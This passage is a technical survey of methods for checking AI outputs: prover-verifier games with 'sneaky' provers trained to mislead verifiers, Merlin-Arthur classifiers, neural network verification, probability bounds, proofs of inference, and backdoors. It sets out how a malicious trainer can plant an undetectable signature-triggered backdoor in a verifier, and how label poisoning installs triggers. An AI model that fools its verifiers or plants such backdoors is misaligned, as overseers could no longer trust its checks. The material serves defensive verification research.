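Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced these games for yes-or-no questions. The prover reads a problem $x$ and sends one message $z$. The verifier then gives a probability $v(1 \mid x,z)$ that the answer is yes and $v(0 \mid x,z)$ that it is no. If $y$ is the correct answer, the two sides try to minimise

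$$L_V = \mathbb{E}[-\log v(y \mid x,z)], \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}[-\log v(1 \mid x,z)].$$

The prover and verifier have the same objective when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can gain only by misleading the verifier.

Training can settle at an equilibrium, where neither the prover nor the verifier can lower its own loss by changing its strategy. Whether an equilibrium is good depends on which of them commits to a strategy first and when the problem appears.

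| Order of moves | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits before it sees the problem, and the prover responds | Exactly the complete and sound protocols |
| Both commit at once, then the problem appears | All complete and sound protocols, but also useless ones in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then the problem appears | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
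| The verifier sees the problem before it commits | The verifier outputs the right answer to that one problem and learns no way of checking |

If the verifier commits first, its rule faces the prover's best attack. The verifier's loss is positive if the rule accepts some false claim, or if no prover can satisfy the rule for some true claim. A complete and sound rule brings the loss to zero, so the verifier chooses one. This argument again assumes realizability, meaning that the verifier's options include such a rule.

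Anil and colleagues tested the idea on images of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The prover always argued for the same colour. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and, separately, by optimising the messages directly. The verifier accepted no false claims from the retrained prover and about 1% of those with optimised messages. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim in both tests.

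These attacks matter because high accuracy during training can be misleading. The verifier may have learned to spot false claims from a pattern in the training prover's output that a new prover might not share. Anil and colleagues also point out that the verifier may still accept wrong proofs that are hard to find. Even in their small experiment, they trained the version in which both sides commit at once, because computing gradients for the verifier-first game, the one whose equilibria are all sound, takes a lot of computation.

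### When an equilibrium is a valid proof system

The theorem about verifier-first games requires a perfect verifier that uses no randomness. That excludes the most powerful interactive proofs, which depend on coin tosses and allow a small error. Hammond and Adam-Day drop this requirement for the one-message game and consider a verifier that can only reach errors with $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$. They find that being an equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid proof system.

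A valid system need not be at an equilibrium, because its prover may be playing a suboptimal strategy, which is fairly harmless. In one example, the verifier always accepts true claims, and no prover can get a false claim accepted with a probability above 5/8, so the system is valid. But the prover gets false claims accepted only 3/8 of the time and could do better by switching strategy, so the pair is not at an equilibrium.

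The failure of sufficiency is more serious, because it means training could reach an equilibrium and still produce an invalid verifier. The example printed in the paper doesn't establish this. It relies on a prover strategy that is never the best response, since another strategy sends the same messages on three of the four problems and a more convincing one on the fourth. A simpler example does work. Suppose the prover can only pass on one of three claims. One is true and makes up 30% of cases, one is a common false claim (60%), and one is a rare false claim (10%). The verifier can choose at random among three rules:

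- Rule A rejects only the common false claim.
- Rule B rejects only the rare false claim.
- Rule C rejects everything.

An even mix of A and B always accepts the true claim and accepts each false claim half the time. Its error rates add up to 0.5, so it is valid. But the mix with the lowest average loss uses A 75% of the time, C 25% of the time, and B never. It rejects the true claim 25% of the time and accepts the rare false claim 75% of the time. Its error rates add up to 1, so it is invalid. The rare claim barely affects the average loss, but it matters as much as any other claim for soundness.

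Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy changes both the conversation and the losses. The verifier can now ask questions over several rounds, and the two sides minimise

$$L_V = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad L_P = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s,$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the pair's largest probability of error on any true claim and $\epsilon_s$ its largest on any false one. With these losses, the verifier in the example would prefer the even mix of A and B. They prove that if a problem has any valid proof system, then a prover and verifier form a valid system if and only if they are an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier committing first.

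The theorem uses a loose definition of approximate equilibrium. If a perfect proof system exists, the prover's loss can be up to 1 worse than its best possible value, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The equilibria therefore include every system whose two error rates add up to less than 1. This looseness matters less because repetition can shrink the errors. If both rates are 30%, a majority vote over 200 runs with fresh coin tosses is wrong less than once in eight million times.

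The theorem reduces the problem of finding a proof system to that of finding an equilibrium of this game, but it doesn't provide a way to find an equilibrium.

### From the theorem to a training run

The losses in the theorem involve the worst of all possible problems, and a training run sees only a sample. Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which ordinary training on the average loss would be enough:

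- *Worst-case uniform convergence*: for every strategy, the largest error on a big enough sample is close to the largest error on any problem.
- *Worst-case robustness*: the strategy with the lowest average error on the sample also has nearly the lowest possible worst-case error on it, up to a gap $\rho$.

Under both conditions, the worst-case error of the trained strategy is, with high probability, at most $\rho + \epsilon$ above the best achievable.

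They derive the first condition for problems in a bounded space, if the error changes only gradually between similar problems. A sample large enough to cover the whole space then contains a problem close to the worst one. Suppose problems are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the error can change by at most 0.1 over a distance of 0.1 in any coordinate. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 280 billion samples, and each additional dimension multiplies this by more than ten.

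A program's correctness doesn't vary gradually with its text. In Hammond and Adam-Day's data on code, the median difference between a correct program and its faulty copy is seven character edits. A verifier that overlooks these edits gives both programs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

To get the second condition, they assume that large errors are never rare. Let $W$ be the worst-case error of the trained strategy, and let $\phi(\tau)$ be a lower bound on the share of problems whose error is within $\tau$ of the worst, whatever the strategy. Then

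$$\rho = \min_\tau\big[(1-\phi(\tau))\,W + \phi(\tau)\,\tau\big].$$

If $W = 1$ and 1% of problems have an error within 0.1 of the worst, then $\tau = 0.1$ gives a bound of 0.991. Since no error can exceed 1, this bound rules out almost nothing. It becomes useful only if large errors are common, and then ordinary testing would find them anyway. A developer would want the theorem to cover a loophole that affects one problem in a million, but the bound is too weak to help there.

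The two conditions also concern a fixed prover and verifier, so they limit the effect of changing the problem but not of changing the prover.

An alternative is to add a third player that searches for the problems with the largest errors. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this leaves the equilibria unchanged. The third player must be able to produce any possible problem, have the correct label for each claim, and find the single worst problem.

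The next difficulty is that gradient methods find local equilibria at best. The paper cites a result that training converges to the neighbourhood of a local verifier-first equilibrium if the verifier learns much more slowly than the prover and takes the prover's reaction into account. This result applies only near such an equilibrium, where small changes don't help either side, so a very different attack may still fool the verifier. Computing the prover's reaction also requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is intractable for large models. One substitute that needs less computation may fail to converge, and the paper's experiments used simpler training.

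Finally, training supplies only one prover. If it fails to find an attack, a larger model or a longer training run may still succeed.

### Graphs and faulty programs

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on two tasks. In the first, small neural networks were trained to classify whether two graphs of 7 to 11 nodes have the same structure. The researchers chose the pairs so that the verifier's network was too shallow to distinguish all of them on its own. With 10,000 pairs, the multi-round game made classification nearly perfect, while the one-message game, debate and a version with two provers did not improve it.

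They attribute this to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for a similar node in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the one-message game. A good reply makes it likely that the graphs match but doesn't prove it, and the strategy has no error bound, unlike the hand-written checker for the same problem.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program solves a programming problem. The data contained 4,877 problems, each with a correct solution and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, both models from 2024. Over eight rounds, each model was fine-tuned on the conversations in which it had earned its reward. Verifiers trained in the multi-round game, with one prover or two, were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

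A measure closer to worst-case error is the share of test cases that the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. This share was much smaller for most protocols than for the verifier trained alone, and it was smallest for the version with two provers. After training, the verifier trained alone was either always right or always wrong about most programs. Most of the interactive verifiers did not show this pattern.

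The count still misses a lot, because a verifier that is wrong about a program 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of failing all ten runs. The test also used the same provers as training, so the results don't show how the frozen verifier would do against a new attacker.

Part of the improvement may also come from a weak baseline. The fine-tuning data included only conversations in which the verifier had guessed right, and this made a verifier that already tended to reject programs reject even more of them. In a second version, the researchers replaced the verifier's guesses with the true labels in 80% of the conversations at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero. The verifier trained alone then became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy rose or fell only slightly. The share of cases that were always wrong fell for every protocol.

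### Robust for 8,000 training steps

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. The same prover was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did. A much smaller verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones without access to the correct answers when it judged them. Each round trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it.

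The theorem by Kirchner and colleagues resembles the one by Anil and colleagues. It assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't fit this assumption. Their definition of soundness covers only sneaky provers from the same model family as the helpful one. For the experiments they relax it further, requiring only that the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions that an attacker finds with limited optimisation.

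Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by training new attackers against each frozen verifier and counting the steps until one succeeded. The attackers used three different reward functions. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps. When the verifier had a thousandth of the compute, two of the three attacks kept working until the last of the five rounds. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

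Two of the attacks counted as successful only if at least 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third counted as successful only if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. A verifier can therefore withstand all 8,000 steps and still accept some wrong solutions. The result is best read as an estimate of how much effort an attack takes, and the researchers describe their attacks as far from complete.

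One of the reward functions also illustrates the problem of telltale habits. It gave the prover credit for being convincing only when its solution was right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one. In training with this reward, the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers think this happened because the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

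The project mainly aimed to make solutions easier for people to check, and it did better at this. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as easily as the starting model's, but the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers.

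### Separating the answer from its write-up

Kim and Lee estimate that this legibility reduced the share of problems solved in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment by about 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%. In February 2026, they proposed to avoid this loss by splitting the prover into a solver and a translator. They first train the solver only for correct answers and freeze it. The translator then learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and learns to argue convincingly for a different one.

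The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on 1,024 test problems, so accuracy hardly changed.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game did far worse here than in the earlier work. Kim and Lee note that its prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning privately first, which may explain part of the gap. The models were small and already old in 2026, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as verifier. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

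Kim and Lee also prove that the equilibria of their game correspond to translators that keep the solver's answer and verifiers that are complete and sound. The proof assumes that some verifier classifies every solution correctly. Since a solution counts as correct if its final answer is, that verifier must be able to identify the correct answer to every problem, which a small verifier that needs help from a stronger model can't do. The proof also assumes that the sneaky translator finds any wrong solution the verifier would accept. Splitting the prover therefore removes most of the loss of accuracy but doesn't narrow the gap between the equilibrium and what training reaches.

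### A bound from measured error rates

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) measures how well the trained models do and derives a bound from the measurements, so it doesn't require training to reach an equilibrium.

The verifier, Arthur, has to classify an input, such as an image, from a small part of it called a feature. One prover, Merlin, picks features that help Arthur find the right class, while a second, Morgana, picks features that mislead Arthur. Arthur isn't told which prover chose the feature and may answer "don't know".

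Morgana is meant to stop Merlin and Arthur from agreeing on a code. In one experiment, the researchers trained Arthur on census records to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin learned to show the "education" field for men and the "working hours" field for women. Arthur could then discriminate by sex using fields that seem unrelated to it. Morgana can exploit such a code by showing each field for the opposite sex. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, either Merlin showed the "sex" field again or Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

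The theorem for two classes bounds the average precision of Merlin's features. To compute this precision, take a random input and the feature Merlin picks from it, then ask how likely another random input with the same feature is to belong to the same class. In each class, suppose Arthur fails with Merlin's features at most a share $\epsilon_c$ of the time and falls for Morgana's at most a share $\epsilon_s$ of the time. Then

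$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s/B}.$$

A tester can estimate $\epsilon_c$, $\epsilon_s$ and the ratio of the class sizes, $B$, from data, but has to assume the other two quantities. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain one of the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur. If Morgana searches badly, $\alpha$ is small, and a low $\epsilon_s$ reveals little.

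The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ is a property of the data, which Wäldchen and colleagues explain with an artificial set of 14 images. The first class has six images with a different fish in each, and one image with six different fruits. The second class has six images with one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so no single feature gives any information about the class, and the precision is 50%. Merlin can still convey the class of 12 of the 14 images by showing a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Morgana can exploit this code only in the other two images. Both error rates are therefore 1/7, and $\kappa$ is 6 because the misleading features appear together in one image of one class but in six separate images of the other.

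The bound depends heavily on the assumptions. With error rates of 1% and classes of equal size, it gives:

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 49% |

A feature with no information already has a precision of 50%, so the last guarantee is uninformative. On pairs of handwritten digits, where Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate the true precision, the bound always stayed below the estimate, as it should if both quantities are moderate. It was close to the estimate for large features and far below it for small ones. The researchers say they currently can't confirm whether a dataset has a small $\kappa$.

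*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025), a follow-up, makes the method practical for complex images. A separate model first describes each image by a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. Turan and colleagues extend the bound to more than two classes but state that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data. They treat the theory as motivation for their method and don't compute the bound in their experiments.

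Even when both values are known, the theorem is weaker than the word "soundness" suggests. Soundness here is averaged over inputs and measured against one particular Morgana, and the conclusion is also an average.

For small inputs, however, a developer can replace both assumptions with proved limits. Wäldchen and colleagues use the example of census records with 14 fields. If a feature consists of seven fields, each record has only 3,432 possible features, and a program can try them all. Morgana then never misses a misleading feature, so $\alpha$ is at least 1. They also prove that $\kappa$ is at most the number of features per input, here 3,432. With $\epsilon_c = 1\%$ and equal classes, guaranteeing a precision of 90% requires an $\epsilon_s$ of about one in 35,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 105,000 records from each class, and Morgana would have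 to fail on all of them. This is a lot of data for a modest guarantee, but the guarantee no longer depends on the attacker's skill, because the program checks every feature an attacker could choose.

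## Proving a trained neural verifier sound

A program can try all 3,432 features of a small census record, but most verifiers have far too many possible inputs to try one by one. Neural network verification covers whole regions of inputs at once by analysing the network's weights. If the analysis proves that a trained verifier rejects every wrong output, the guarantee holds against every prover, regardless of how the verifier was trained. Such proofs exist for small networks with exactly defined tasks. Language-model judges are much larger, and nobody can write down what a proof should establish for most of their tasks.

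### Bounding a network's output

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the region. A verification tool proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

As a toy example, take a verifier that reads one number $x$ and computes the score

$$s(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) - 1.5,$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$ is a function that many neural networks apply at each unit. The verifier accepts if the score is above zero. Suppose the specification counts every $x$ from $-1$ to 1 as wrong. To prove soundness, a tool has to show that $s(x) \le 0$ on that whole range.

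The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

1. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between $-1$ and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score lies between $0+0-1.5 = -1.5$ and $1+1-1.5 = 0.5$.

The upper bound is above zero, so this attempt fails, even though the verifier is sound because its highest true score is $-0.5$. Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because one equals 1 only when $x = 1$ and the other only when $x = -1$.

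A tool can fix this by splitting the region. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second ReLU is always 0, so the score is at most $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The same bound holds on the other half, which completes the proof of soundness.

Linear bounds avoid the split. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These bounds add up to 1 because $x$ cancels, so the score is again at most $-0.5$. The strongest tools combine linear bounds with splitting.

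### Why some proofs take exponential time

Every ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once a tool fixes which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Encoding a logical formula as a network illustrates the difficulty. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true" becomes the unit $\text{ReLU}(b-a-c)$, which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit per condition, the units sum to zero exactly when the whole formula holds.

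The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output that adds up $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable $x$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1 inclusive, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero. A tool that could always answer that question quickly could also solve every such formula quickly, which computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

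Practical networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. ACAS Xu is a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues analysed 45 prototype networks for it, each with 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

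A developer could also look for a network that is easy to verify. Such networks exist in theory, even for verification with plain interval bounds, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the known construction is probably exponential in size.

### What tools could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current tools on shared benchmarks. The table shows results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

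| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 to every colour value | 123 proved, 77 unresolved |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes around reworded sentences | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
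| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

Some ACAS Xu properties originally took days, and now three tools can settle all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties. The transformers' benchmark makes them look somewhat harder to verify than they are, because it leaves out properties that a basic method can prove. But transformers, the architecture behind language models, are also harder to bound because their attention layers multiply two uncertain quantities.

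Suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$. Two valid linear upper bounds on their product are $q-k+1$ and $k-q+1$. At $q=1$ and $k=-1$, the product is $-1$ and the bounds are $3$ and $-1$. At $q=-1$ and $k=1$, the product is again $-1$ but the bounds are $-1$ and $3$, so a tool that uses only one of them gets a poor bound for some inputs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two bounds by taking the smaller. The smaller of two numbers $u$ and $v$ is $u - \text{ReLU}(u-v)$, so existing methods for ReLUs can then find a tighter linear bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested this on small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, and they describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

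Memory is another limit. Standard implementations must hold the weights and the bound coefficients on a single processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), which adapts methods from large-scale training to spread this data over several processors.

Verification tools can also have bugs. The competition penalises incorrect results and missing counterexamples. Across 3,373 problems in the main track, the tool NeuralSAT had 94 such failures and α,β-CROWN had one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so results on this benchmark can't show whether the extra proofs are right. ACT had ten failures on other benchmarks.

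The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems and had no failures. This is an excellent test record, but it doesn't prove that Vibecheck is sound. Requiring tools to output proofs that other programs can check would be more reliable, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations. A proof can therefore fail to hold for the deployed network when a score is very close to the threshold.

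### Why a language-model judge is harder

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a judge could be given $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. Verification tools work with continuous ranges, so they would have to use the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. A box large enough to contain the vectors of two different words also contains many points that represent no word. The judge may give wrong verdicts at those points, and the tool would then report a counterexample that no prover could send.

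The sentence classifiers in the competition take as input a vector of 30 numbers, which a separate language model computes from a sentence. The benchmark takes many rewordings of a sentence and uses the smallest box that contains their vectors. The tools refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties by finding a misclassified point inside the box, but that point need not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the vectors, and it doesn't cover a new rewording whose vector falls outside the box.

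Size is also a problem, since a 7-billion-parameter judge has about 92,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about extending certified bounds to BERT-tiny and GPT-2, both very small by current standards. Many judges also write out their reasoning before the verdict, so they run the network hundreds of times and choose a token at random each time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing verification tools can't handle this combination.

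Better tools and more computing power may reduce these problems, but someone still has to specify the property to prove before a tool can check it. For soundness, they have to define exactly the set of all wrong outputs, which is the input region.

### The specification dilemma

A short handwritten program can check some specifications quickly, such as the one for greatest common divisors when the prover supplies the Bézout coefficients. A developer then has no need to train a network to judge the answers and prove that it rejects every wrong one. The network might still be useful as a fast filter in front of the program, but it would need no soundness proof because the program makes the final decision.

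Soundness can't be proved without a specification, and most essays and medical advice have none. A developer can still specify part of the judge's behavior, for example by requiring it to reject any response that contains no answer. Proving that property would rule out "master keys" such as a lone colon, but the judge could still accept wrong answers that are written out in full.

A learned verifier with a proof is most useful when correctness has an exact definition that takes too long to check. Consider whether a robot that starts in a given state will ever enter an unsafe one. The question is precise, but a simulation would have to run forever to confirm that the answer is no. A network can learn to label states as safe, and these labels are sound if two conditions hold for every state:

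- A state that the network labels safe is not itself unsafe.
- One step of the system takes a state that the network labels safe to another state that it labels safe.

The network then serves as the barrier certificate, which was a formula in LLM2Cert. Each condition covers at most one step, so a tool can check it over the whole range of states.

The competition's safety certificates are networks of this kind, for systems described by two to six numbers. The tools proved both conditions for six of the networks and found violations in the other six. A trained neural verifier can therefore have a worst-case proof, at least relative to the equations that describe the system. The computationally intensive analysis happens once, and each later check takes a single pass through a small network.

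This works because a question about the unlimited future reduces to conditions on a single step, and because the input is only a few numbers. Other specifications that are hard to check lack these advantages. "This program never crashes" is exact, but a soundness proof for a learned verifier of programs would have to cover every possible program, and nobody has a similar set of simple conditions for a network that reads code. If the prover can supply a certificate, such as a Lean proof that the program doesn't crash, checking it takes little computation and the learned verifier is again unnecessary.

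### Robustness certificates

Most of the competition's image benchmarks concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A certificate for input $x$ and distance $\epsilon$ proves that every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ gets the same answer as $x$. If a judge wrongly accepts $x$, the certificate proves that it also accepts every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

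Researchers often report the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate. In one case from Ladner and colleagues, a network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and 66.0% correctly with a certificate for changes of at most 2/255. For changes of at most 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. The certified figures account for the worst small change to each image, but they are averages over images, so the network may still misclassify a new image.

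For text, the small changes usually represent synonym swaps. A robustness certificate for a judge would therefore help against a prover that swaps words until a wrong answer passes, but not against one that writes a different wrong answer.

### Probability bounds for a single prompt

BEAVER works with far larger models. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It takes one prompt at a time and bounds the probability that the model's response has some property. It only has to run the model, not analyse the model's behaviour over a region.

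The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model gives the probability of every branch. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved response. If the response is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is complete, a separate program called the "oracle" checks whether it has the property.

One could apply this to a judge that has received a particular wrong answer. Suppose that after some steps, the complete responses that reject the answer have a total probability of 90%, and those that accept it have 4%. The other 6% is unresolved, so the judge accepts this answer with a probability between 4% and 10%. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from repeated runs, and more steps tighten them.

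But soundness requires a bound for every wrong answer, and BEAVER would need a new calculation for each one. Long reasoning is also a problem because it spreads the probability over an enormous number of responses. For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sample reasoning traces and bound only the answers that follow them.

Researchers used BEAVER to look for prompts that can produce insecure code, private data or toxic text. With the same budget, BEAVER certified prompts as risky in up to 7.6 times as many cases as a sampling-based method. The researchers also drew prompts at random from a set of adversarial contexts and concluded with 95% confidence that, for each model and task, at least 42% of the contexts in the set were risky.

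Whether a response counts as "risky" depends on the oracle, which may itself be a learned classifier or a language-model judge. The bounds then describe how often that oracle would approve of the model's responses. If the oracle is wrong, the bounds on its approval rate are still valid, but they may not bound how often the responses are actually risky.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

When a judge runs on someone else's server, the user can't tell whether the operator has replaced it with a cheaper model or made up the verdict. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a stated model produced a stated output.

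*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers every token of a response. It builds on the sum-check protocol, a method from the 1989 work on interactive proofs for counting problems. It can prove about 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, so a verdict with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 12 minutes to prove. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster check with a weaker guarantee than a full proof. The server first commits to the value of every unit in the network, so that it can't change them later. The user picks a random output unit and recomputes it from the units that feed into it, then picks one of those units and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input. The server's work takes milliseconds, whereas an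 earlier system that produces full proofs takes about 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

In experiments by Anchuri and colleagues, the check always caught a server that had used a model with very different behaviour. A server could instead try to construct false values that pass most checks. Every attack the researchers tried failed, but they only conjecture that such a forgery is hard.

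As with Freivalds' test on an untrusted server, these guarantees show that the computation was done correctly, not that the judge is accurate. If a judge wrongly accepts "Thought Process:" as a correct solution, an honest server can still prove that the judge accepted it.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A user may also receive the verifier itself from someone they don't trust. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show how a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier. Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone with the public key can check the signature. Applied to a verifier, it works like this:

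1. The trainer creates a secret key and a public key, and trains an ordinary verifier.
2. The trainer adds a rule that accepts any output whose minor details, such as spacing, encode a valid signature of the rest.
3. To get a wrong output accepted, the trainer signs it and adjusts those details.

The backdoored verifier behaves exactly like the ordinary one unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester running it would have to forge a signature to find a difference, and the construction relies on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can do this. Testing on a clean sample of any practical size, or a long search by a new prover, would therefore not reveal the backdoor. The soundness error is still 1, because the trainer can get any suitable wrong output accepted every time.

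Someone who reads the verifier's code could still notice the signature check. The paper's second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It applies to simpler learning algorithms that draw random features and then fit a model on top of them. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but draws the features from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a lattice-related problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

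Undetectable backdoors also limit what verification tools can do. A sound tool can never prove a backdoored verifier correct. If a fast, sound tool could usually prove honestly trained verifiers of this kind correct, its success or failure would therefore reveal the backdoor. The construction rules this out, so the tool must fail on almost all the honest verifiers too. A trainer can avoid this limit by supplying more than the weights, for example evidence that the random features came from a public source that nobody controls.

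The result depends on what the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the training labels. If ordinary training can install a secret trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, anyone with an equally large set can run the same training and recover the rule. Training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

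Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attack and the recovery succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the secret made recovery a hard cryptographic problem.

A builder who trains a verifier on purchased labels is therefore in a better position than one who downloads a finished model. But Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a builder may not have until someone has used the backdoor. The theorem also covers only recovering the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

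Another response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Kaneko cites *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which does this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable algebraic structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function $f$ of the input, with arithmetic in a finite field. To evaluate it at $x$, the user picks a random $r$, asks the model for $f(x+r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtracts. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so the attacker can't choose an $x$ that sets off the backdoor. If the model is right on most inputs, repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the most common result gives the correct answer with high probability. The method is closely related to program checking. No similar structure is known for judgements about essays or informal proofs.

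## Verifying answers whose correctness has no formal definition

Essays, advice, plans and informal arguments have no exact definition of correctness, but a soundness theorem can still apply to them if we define correctness by a trusted judge's decisions. Suppose Bob asks a model to draft a rental contract. We could call the contract correct if a particular lawyer, asked about each clause separately, would accept them all. Theorists treat such a judge as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. An oracle can also represent a database or the web.

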